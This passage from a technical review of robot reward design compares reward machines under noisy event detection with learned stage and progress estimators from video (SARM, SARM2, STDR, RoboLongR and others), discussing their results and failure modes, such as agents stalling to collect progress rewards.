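In tests by Baert and colleagues, the program sometimes missed an event because the image didn't quite match the prototype, even though the block was in the right place. The reward machine then stayed in the same state, and the agent could stall until the episode ended.

A false detection instead moves the machine ahead too early. Suppose the grasp test wrongly comes out true while the red cube lies on the table. In a chain without return edges, the machine moves to u₁ and can leave it only when the robot lifts the cube. The robot has already received the reward for grasping, so nothing rewards it for lowering the gripper again. A policy that has learned to go straight up in u₁ raises an empty gripper and may wait there until time runs out. A false success is worse because no edge leaves the finished state.

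Counterfactual experience multiplies the error. When the gripper is empty and the cube is on the table, the correct label is empty, and the cube machine should stay in u₀ or return to it from any other state. If the label wrongly contains h, all four replayed steps are wrong, because the machine moves from u₀ to u₁, stays in u₁ or u₂ if it starts there, and moves from u₃ to u₂.

Parac and colleagues keep a probability for every machine state, and their shaping rewards the change in the average potential, weighted by those probabilities. In the earlier example, a reported grasp makes u₁ 83% likely. With potentials from value iteration, the shaping reward is then −0.09, compared with 0 for a certain grasp and −0.51 for a certain miss, so a doubtful reading has less influence on the agent.

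Their system, published in October 2026, also learns the reward machine while the agent trains. It draws ten plausible event sequences from each uncertain record, weights them by how often they come up, and searches for a small machine that explains most of that weight. If the machine's predictions differ too much from how attempts actually ended, the system learns a new one. The system assumes that the true outcome of every attempt is known for certain, which on a robot would need a person or a very reliable success test.

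They tested it in a grid world, where an agent fetches coffee or visits places in order, and in a simulation where the agent touches coloured balls in sequence, but not on robots. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. With 90% accurate sensors, the learned machines did about as well as perfect hand-written ones, while an earlier method that ignores noise did much worse. With 80% accuracy, agents coped with sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five, since longer sequences are less likely to be recorded without an error.

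When three sensors were noisy in the coffee task, the learned machine beat the hand-written one. The hand-written machine allowed a direct jump to the finish if coffee and office were detected together, and the small chance of this happening by mistake built up at every step until the program ended the attempt. A designer who adds a shortcut edge, for instance from reaching straight to in place, can expect the same problem from a noisy detector.

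The probabilities can also become too extreme. Parac and colleagues describe an agent that stays in one spot and gets the same uncertain reading three times. The update treats the readings as independent evidence, so the probability that the event happened rises from 65% to 96% although the agent has learned nothing new. This made little difference in their experiments, but it could matter more on a robot with a worn fingertip sensor, which may give the same wrong reading for as long as the hand stays still.

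### When the reward itself is random

Rewards can vary even when every label is correct. For example, a grasp bonus based on measured force might be 0.9 on one attempt and 1.1 on the next. This is a minor problem if the designer has written the reward machine. Corazza and colleagues show that only the average reward on each edge affects which policy is best, and that Q-learning with the machine still finds that policy.

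Noise in the rewards becomes a serious problem when a program has to infer the machine from them. A method that assumes exact rewards treats 0.9 and 1.1 as evidence of different histories and keeps adding states to explain them. Corazza and colleagues instead let each edge give a random reward within a known range. Their program looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards are close enough to every recorded reward. This fails if the rewards on two edges differ so little that the noise hides the difference.

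The experiments compared the method with an older one that assumes exact rewards, and with a simple alternative that repeats each surprising attempt many times and averages the results. The tasks were a grid world where an agent mines ore and sells it at varying prices, and a small crop-farming problem. The older method ran out of time on both. The averaging method learned more slowly on the first and got stuck on the second, where the agent rarely saw the same sequence twice. A robot would have the same difficulty because it can hardly repeat a grasp exactly. The work, first presented in 2022 and extended in 2025, includes no robot experiments.

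### Compared with hand-written stage code

Replaying steps and computing potentials both depend on separating the task's memory from the rest of the reward. Ordinary code can do this too. For example, a designer could replay a DexPBT step with the lifted flag set to true and then to false, as long as the reward function takes the flag as an input. Reward machines require this separation and come with general methods that work on any machine, including one that a program has inferred.

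It also places greater demands on the event detectors, because the robot needs them after training as well. In the two-cube task, the robot must detect four events reliably, even though only one machine state holds any real memory.

| Study | Tested on | One action | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* | Simulated arm | A whole pick or place | The same agent without the shaping, the machine state, or both |
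| Baert and colleagues | Simulated arm | A whole pick and place | A machine with exact block positions |
| *ARM-FM* | Simulated arm | A small gripper movement | A success-only reward |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated and real hand | A small hand or finger movement | Earlier grasping methods |
| Parac and colleagues | Grid world, moving balls | One step or push | Hand-written machines and methods without noise handling |
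| Corazza and colleagues | Grid world, crop farming | One step or farming action | Other ways of inferring machines |

None of the three studies on simulated arms compares a reward machine with a well-tuned staged reward. In two of them, scripted motions handle the contact, so the difficulties of thresholds, flicker and release hardly arise. Their agents never have to learn when a grip is firm enough or how to open the fingers without knocking over the stack. The nut-and-peg task in *ARM-FM* and the five-fingered hand of Li and colleagues come closer to contact-rich work.

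The tasks in the robot studies also don't need a reward machine's memory, since recomputed flags could detect every stage. The case for a reward machine is stronger on a task like the two spring-back buttons, but none of these studies tests a robot on such a task.

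## Estimating the stage from images

Most of the stage tests described so far use exact positions and forces from a simulator. A robot learning on real hardware usually has only camera images and its own joint angles, and recordings of people operating a robot by remote control contain little else. Since 2025, several groups have trained neural networks to estimate the stage from video. They use the estimates as a reward for reinforcement learning and to pick out the useful parts of recorded demonstrations.

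### One network for the stage, another for progress

The usual design has two networks. The first takes recent images and picks the current stage k from a fixed list. The second takes the images and the chosen stage, and estimates τ, the fraction of that stage the robot has completed. If stage j makes up a share α_j of the whole task and the shares add up to 1, the estimated progress is

$$\hat y = \sum_{j<k} \alpha_j + \alpha_k\,\tau$$

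This number runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. If all K stages have equal shares, it equals the offset form of the highest-stage reward, ((k − 1) + τ)/K. In a five-stage cube task, a robot halfway through the third stage then scores 0.5. The end of one stage scores the same as the start of the next, so the ordering condition holds only with equality at that boundary.

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives each stage a share based on how long it usually takes, while *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (STDR) uses equal shares.

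### Labelling the training videos

A network that learns to estimate progress needs training videos with a progress value for every frame. The simplest label is the fraction of time elapsed, so frame 300 of 1,000 is labeled 30%. This works badly when a stage varies in length. Suppose two people each fetch a T-shirt in 6 seconds. One flattens it in 14 seconds and the other in 74, and each then takes 40 seconds to fold it and put it away. The shirt is flat after 20 of 60 seconds in one recording and after 80 of 120 in the other, so the same flat shirt is labeled 0.33 and 0.67. Chen and colleagues report that such labels for a flat shirt can range from 0.2 to 0.8.

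For SARM, people instead mark the first and last frame of each stage, and a program averages each stage's share of the time over all the recordings. For T-shirts, the shares are 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it to the centre of the table, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for putting it away. A shirt that has just been flattened now always scores 0.35. Inside a stage the labels still follow elapsed time, so a pause during folding counts as progress. The shares also measure duration rather than importance, so grabbing the shirt adds only 0.05 even though every later stage depends on it.

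STDR needs no human labelling. It gives Qwen3, a model that reads text and images, a task description and evenly spaced frames from expert videos, and Qwen3 returns the first and last frame of each stage. STDR treats these boundaries as rough and trains smaller networks on them to estimate the stage during reinforcement learning, when Qwen3 is no longer used.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) returned to labeling frames by elapsed time in *SARM2*. Their model learns to predict −(T − t)/T for frame t of a T-frame recording, which is the elapsed-time label minus 1. They found this easier to adapt to attempts of varying length. But it brings back the inconsistency that SARM's labels removed, because the flat shirt again gets a different value in each recording and the network can only learn an average.

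### What the networks receive

SARM's networks receive the first frame of the attempt, eight more frames taken one second apart, and the robot's joint angles. Only the first frame is marked with its position in the sequence, which makes it harder for the networks to work out progress by counting frames. Adding wrist cameras to the single overhead camera made almost no difference.

Every new task needs new stage labels under this design. SARM2 avoids this by recognising types of action that recur across tasks, such as picking up, placing, pouring, inserting, folding and pressing. The researchers found that 21 types covered more than 90% of 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. They trained the first network on three hours of each type, plus a 22nd class for everything else.

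The action type alone doesn't always identify the stage. A robot that clears ten plates from a table picks up ten times, so "picking up" doesn't indicate which plate it has reached. A second network therefore estimates progress through the whole task from the images, joint angles, task name and predicted action type. It contains ten small sub-networks. For each frame, the action type determines which of eight selectors to use, and that selector chooses two of the sub-networks. Removing the action-type estimate raised the average squared error on unseen demonstrations from 0.020 to 0.034.

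The same error was 0.036 for ReWiND, an earlier model that estimates progress directly, without stages. In its abstract, SARM2 claims an 80% reduction over the strongest competing methods. In the overall figures, the reduction is 44% compared with ReWiND, and about 80% only compared with general-purpose models that the researchers hadn't trained on their tasks.

### Checks for unfamiliar images

An agent learning by trial and error produces scenes that no expert video contains, and a network's output on such scenes can be almost anything. STDR has two checks for this problem and a third for grasps.

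The first check uses a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds the recent frames badly, the program treats them as unfamiliar and resets the stage to the first one. The second applies to progress within the stage. It measures the distance d between the current image's features and those of the expert videos, then mixes the network's estimate with the progress value of the most similar expert frames:

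$$p = g\,p_{\text{net}} + (1-g)\,p_{\text{expert}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\kappa d}}$$

Beyond a set distance, p becomes 0. The researchers say the network's estimate dominates when the scene is familiar. In the formula as printed, though, g can't exceed one half because κ is positive and d is never negative, so the expert frames always count at least as much as the network's estimate.

The third check is the grasp module described earlier, which keeps the task in the grasp stage until a small network detects a firm grip.

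With the stages numbered from 0, the reward is (k + p)/K at each step and 1 at success. In a four-stage task, a reset during the last stage cuts the reward from at least 0.75 to at most 0.25. This is sensible when a cube has been dropped in an odd position, but a valid new way of doing the task would be penalized in the same way if its images were unfamiliar. The reward at the end of the last stage is also almost as high as the reward for success, so the policy has little incentive to finish and can stall.

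### Filtering recorded demonstrations

SARM's main use is to choose what a robot should imitate. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, including the clumsy ones. Chen and colleagues collected 200 hours of T-shirt folding and used SARM to weight each short stretch of 25 actions, a little under a second, by the progress it made:

$$\Delta = \hat y_{t+25} - \hat y_t$$

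A stretch that gains more than 0.01, a pace that corresponds to finishing the whole task in roughly 90 seconds, gets a weight of 1. A stretch that loses progress gets 0. Stretches in between get a partial weight based on how they compare with the recent average.

All the policies started from Pi0, a publicly available vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements). The table shows the number of successes in 12 attempts at the end of training.

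| Training data | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| 20 hours of recordings under two minutes, equal weights | 7 | 0 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

The gain over equal weights is too large to be chance. The gap between SARM and ReWiND is weaker evidence, at four or five attempts out of 12. Halfway through training, the gap was wider for flat shirts (7 against 1) and the same for crumpled ones (6 against 1).

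Errors in a stage estimate do less harm when it is used to filter demonstrations than when it is used as a reward in reinforcement learning. In filtering, a wrong score changes the weight of an action that a person chose, and the policy cannot produce more of the situations that the network scores wrongly. A reinforcement learning agent can, because it collects its own data and repeats whatever scores well.

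### Learning from estimated rewards

STDR trained agents from scratch on 14 simulated tasks: eight from Meta-World, three from ManiSkill and three in a simulated kitchen. It used 30 expert videos per task and four runs per method. On several of the harder Meta-World tasks, the agents matched or beat those trained on the hand-written reward, which uses exact positions. Success rates on ManiSkill were more mixed.

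| Task | STDR | Hand-written reward | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube to a target | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Push a cube to a target | 94.3% | 93.1% | 0% |
| PickCube | 63.2% | 96.1% | 1.0% |

The image-based reward falls short on the one task that needs a grasp. The researchers note elsewhere that the gripper often fills only a small part of the image, which makes a grasp hard to recognise. VIP and LIV, two older methods that reward similarity to a goal image, got no higher than about 5% on any of the three tasks.

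The researchers removed each part of the reward in turn on two tasks (opening a window and pressing a button) and found that both parts mattered. With only the stage number, agents learned late and results varied widely between runs. With only progress, the final success rate was lower.

On hardware, they scored recorded videos rather than training a robot. They used ten successes per task for training, and five more plus several failures for testing. The scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed low in the failures. SARM has also had only a small test in reinforcement learning, on a simulated cube-picking task. Chen and colleagues report that it improved a policy already trained by imitation, but they compared it with further imitation, not with a reward based on exact positions.

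SARM2 went furthest towards learning on hardware. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning on the same recordings, with rewards from SARM2. The robot then made 50 to 100 attempts per round, SARM2 scored them, and a learning algorithm trained a small add-on network to correct the policy's actions. After three rounds, the researchers compared three sources of reward, all starting from the same policy. One was Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that they adapted to the tasks in the same way. It has about 4 billion parameters, while SARM2 has roughly 200 million.

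| Reward | Fold shorts from flat (of 12) | Fold shorts from crumpled (of 12) | Clean a whiteboard (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Success only | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Robometer | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| SARM2 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

The researchers interpret the fall from 4 to 2 as evidence that a success signal can make a policy worse on a long task, but a difference of two attempts out of 12 could easily be chance. SARM2 led in all three columns. It did worst on crumpled shorts, where the reward stayed flat or became noisy while the robot flattened them.

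Before the first round, the method also needed two to three hours of human labelling per task. People went through about 100 attempts and marked stretches as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. The researchers also used these labels to discourage an unwanted technique. The early policy sometimes held the whiteboard by the lower bar of its stand, so the board wobbled under the eraser. The board still got cleaner, but they labelled those stretches as adjustment, with zero reward, and the trained policy stopped holding the board that way.

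### Mistaking one stage for another

Estimating the wrong stage usually does more harm than misjudging progress within the right one. In SARM's T-shirt task, a robot halfway through flattening should score 0.225. An error of a tenth of the stage in the progress estimate changes the score by 0.025, but if the first network predicts folding instead, the score is between 0.35 and 0.90. In the filtering method, one such error marks one stretch of a demonstration as excellent and, when the estimate returns to normal, the next as worthless.

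Some pairs of stages look almost the same, such as when the fingers still grip a red cube resting in place on the green one and when they have just let go. SARM2's action-type network was right on 85% of frames overall, but its accuracy ranged from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella, with 71% for laying a table. The action type is only one of the progress network's inputs, so an error in it doesn't always cause an error in the reward.

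One remedy is to have a separate check confirm the network's output before the robot acts on it. *Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses stage estimates to run a robot rather than to train one. A network adapted from Robometer estimates progress within the current subtask and signals when the next one should begin. The robot switches subtasks only after GPT-6.1 Sol, a large general-purpose model, has checked the recent images and actions.

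The system also triggers a check when the smoothed progress estimate falls by about 0.2 (lost progress), swings back and forth (flicker), or stays within a band of 0.1 for 64 steps (a stall). On nine simulated tasks that require memory, the robot succeeded in 99.6% of attempts, compared with 75.6% for the best competing method that also used a large model. A reward model could use the same tests, since each one needs only the score's recent history.

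### Missed steps and convincing failures

A network that judges mainly by the current image can give a full score to an attempt that missed a step, as when the robot closes the empty drawer. SARM's inputs cover the first frame and about the last eight seconds. If the robot should have put the object in the drawer 20 seconds ago, those images don't show whether it did.

RoboLongR, the method of Chen and colleagues that trains on recordings with swapped segments, adds a memory to deal with this. Its network attends to 100 frames at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. It has no separate stage network and uses stages only to construct the swapped examples. It finds the stage boundaries automatically. In the first round of training it cuts each recording into equal parts, and in the second it cuts where the network's own progress curve bends sharply, which may not be where a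 person would put a boundary.

The researchers trained RoboLongR's reward on 88 simulated tasks and a collection of real recordings, then used it on 18 other long tasks. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 7.8% of attempts, and further training on the reward raised this to 31.8%, 9.2 percentage points above the best alternative. On the nine tasks with a strict physical order, RoboLongR scored 37.8% and ReWiND 23.6%. RoboLongR's average on the other nine, where the order is more flexible, works out to about 26%. Training on order would be expected to help more on ordered tasks, although the tasks also differ in other ways. On four real-robot tasks, RoboLongR succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, compared with 25% for the comparison method.

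The reward also has the stalling problem described earlier, because the agent receives the progress score at every step and the episode ends at success with no bonus. With γ = 0.99, a robot that holds the task at a score of 0.9 for the remaining 400 steps receives a discounted total of about 88, while one that finishes at once receives at most 1. The researchers acknowledge this incentive, and their correction for high-scoring failures counteracts it, since an attempt that hovers until time runs out is a failure with a high score. However, the correction requires three such failures in a row on the same task, so an agent that finishes every third attempt and hovers in the others never triggers it.

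Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 real attempts at folding a T-shirt, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. They classified each attempt from its estimated progress curve alone, getting 35 right with SARM and 27 with ReWiND. In one failed attempt, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and put it in the corner where folded shirts go. ReWiND gave this a high score, while SARM's estimate stayed low. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM's lead was only 30 to 28, and it missed two successes that ReWiND recognised.

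### Taking credit back

Progress nearly always increases in expert videos, so a network trained on them may never learn to lower its estimate. STDR penalises any fall in progress between consecutive frames during training. In STDR's real-robot videos, VIP and LIV kept giving high rewards after the robot dropped the object.

The common remedy, from ReWiND, is to play part of a recording backwards. SARM appends up to four earlier frames in reverse order, so a training sequence may end with the shirt less folded than before. Without these sequences, SARM sorted 30 of the 36 attempts correctly instead of 35. A reversed grasp only approximates a drop, though, because the cube returns to the table between the fingers instead of falling or rolling away.

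Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, write the loss of credit into the labels. They divide a video into subtasks, each a run of actions on the same object, and give every type of action a fixed weight based on how long it usually takes. An action that advances the task earns its full weight. An attempt that only engages the object earns half, temporarily. A later action that undoes the result takes the credit away again. Progress at time t is

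$$p_t = \frac{\text{credit earned so far} - \text{credit revoked so far}}{\text{final net credit} + \text{weight of actions still needed}}$$

Suppose a grasp has a weight of 2 and a placement a weight of 3.

| What happens | Change in credit | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| The fingers touch the cube but don't secure it | +1 | 0.2 |
| The cube slips away | −1 | 0 |
| The fingers grasp it firmly | +2 | 0.4 |
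| The robot places it | +3 | 1 |

The second term in the denominator matters when a recording stops early. If this recording ended after the firm grasp, the missing placement would still count, and the final score would be 0.4 instead of 1. If the reward were the change in this score, dropping the object would give a negative reward that cancels the reward for grasping it, as in potential-based shaping.

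A language model that takes video as input drafts the labels, and people check all of the test set but only a sample of the training set, which contains over 800 hours of robot and human video. The researchers then trained a network called NimCritic on these labels. For long tasks, a separate model cuts the video into subtasks, NimCritic scores each one from zero, and a formula adds up the scores, weighted by length. The formula keeps the final score of every earlier subtask fixed, so if the robot knocks over the first cube while handling the third, the label drops but the combined estimate keeps the credit for that cube, unless the separate score for the whole task reflects the mistake.

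The formula also needs the length of every subtask, including later ones, so as written it can score only finished recordings. NimCritic's accuracy in judging whether an attempt had succeeded was 0.82, about 65% higher than that of a method based on GPT-6 Sol. Xu and colleagues' main results show how well the scores match human judgements, and don't include a robot trained on the scores.

### Stage rules for policies that use images

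A policy can work from images even if its training reward doesn't. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes vision-language-action models in simulation, using hand-written rules to define the stages. In a pick-and-place task, the grasp stage starts when the gripper touches the object, transport starts when the object rises above a small height, and placing starts when it is close to its goal.

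Training has three steps. The model first imitates demonstrations. It then learns from pairs of attempts, one better than the other. Earlier methods compare whole attempts, so if the robot reaches and grasps well but misses the target, training discourages the good grasp along with the bad placement. STARE compares the same stage in two attempts, and only when the robot completed the stage before it. The comparison also takes into account how well the robot carried out the stage, for instance its average distance from the object while reaching. In the last step, the model practises in simulation with a shaped reward,

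$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi_{k'}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_k(s_t)$$

where k and k′ are the stages before and after the step. For reaching, Φ is a sigmoid of 1 − d/d_k, where d is the distance to the object and d_k sets the scale. It peaks at about 0.73 when the gripper arrives. Because this potential contains no stage number, entering a new stage can lower it. If the next stage's potential started at 0.5, the robot would receive about −0.24 for moving forward at γ = 0.99. As with any potential, later payments cancel the loss if the agent observes the stage.

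The researchers report success rates of 98.0% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated versions of real-robot tasks, and 96.4% on ManiSkill tasks. The rules depend on exact object positions, so continuing this training on a real robot would require one of the image-based estimators or some other way to measure the positions.

### Compared with simulator tests

Simulator tests and image-based estimates fail in different ways.

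| | Simulator test | Estimate from images |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | A threshold or reference point accepts the wrong state | Two states that look alike get the same stage |
| Same state seen twice | Same answer | Lighting, viewpoint or recent frames can change the answer |
| Unfamiliar state | The same rule applies | Output is unpredictable unless a check catches it |
| After a drop | A recomputed flag turns off | Depends on whether training included lost progress |
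| Finding the error | Read the code or script a test case | Compare scores with attempts that people have judged |

Randomly changing the brightness of the images reduced SARM's correct classifications from 35 to 32 of 36, a small loss for that kind of disturbance. Brightness does not affect a simulator test, but the test repeats the same mistake every time the agent exploits it, as with the flipped brick. An image-based model could also repeat its mistakes, and they are harder to find because there is no line of code to inspect.

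STDR's PickCube result, 63% against 96%, is the closest to a direct comparison. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a wrong stage, because the two rewards also differ in their formula and in how they measure progress within a stage. Running STDR's formula with the simulator's exact stage would separate these effects. Similarly, giving SARM2's progress network the true action type would show how much a 58% accuracy hurts performance.

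The learned models also lack a common test. SARM2 and RoboLongR both compare their models with ReWiND, but SARM2's benchmark and RoboLongR's simulated experiments leave out SARM. Most of the tests of scoring accuracy use demonstrations or attempts recorded in advance. None of these studies counts how often each kind of error appears while an agent trains on the reward, when it has both the opportunity and the incentive to find those errors.

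The studies also don't compare the work involved. SARM's T-shirt model used 700 labelled recordings, while the stage tests for DrS's cabinet doors took seven lines of code. On a real robot, those tests would need a way to measure the door's angle and the grip on its handle, and a fair comparison would include the work of building it.
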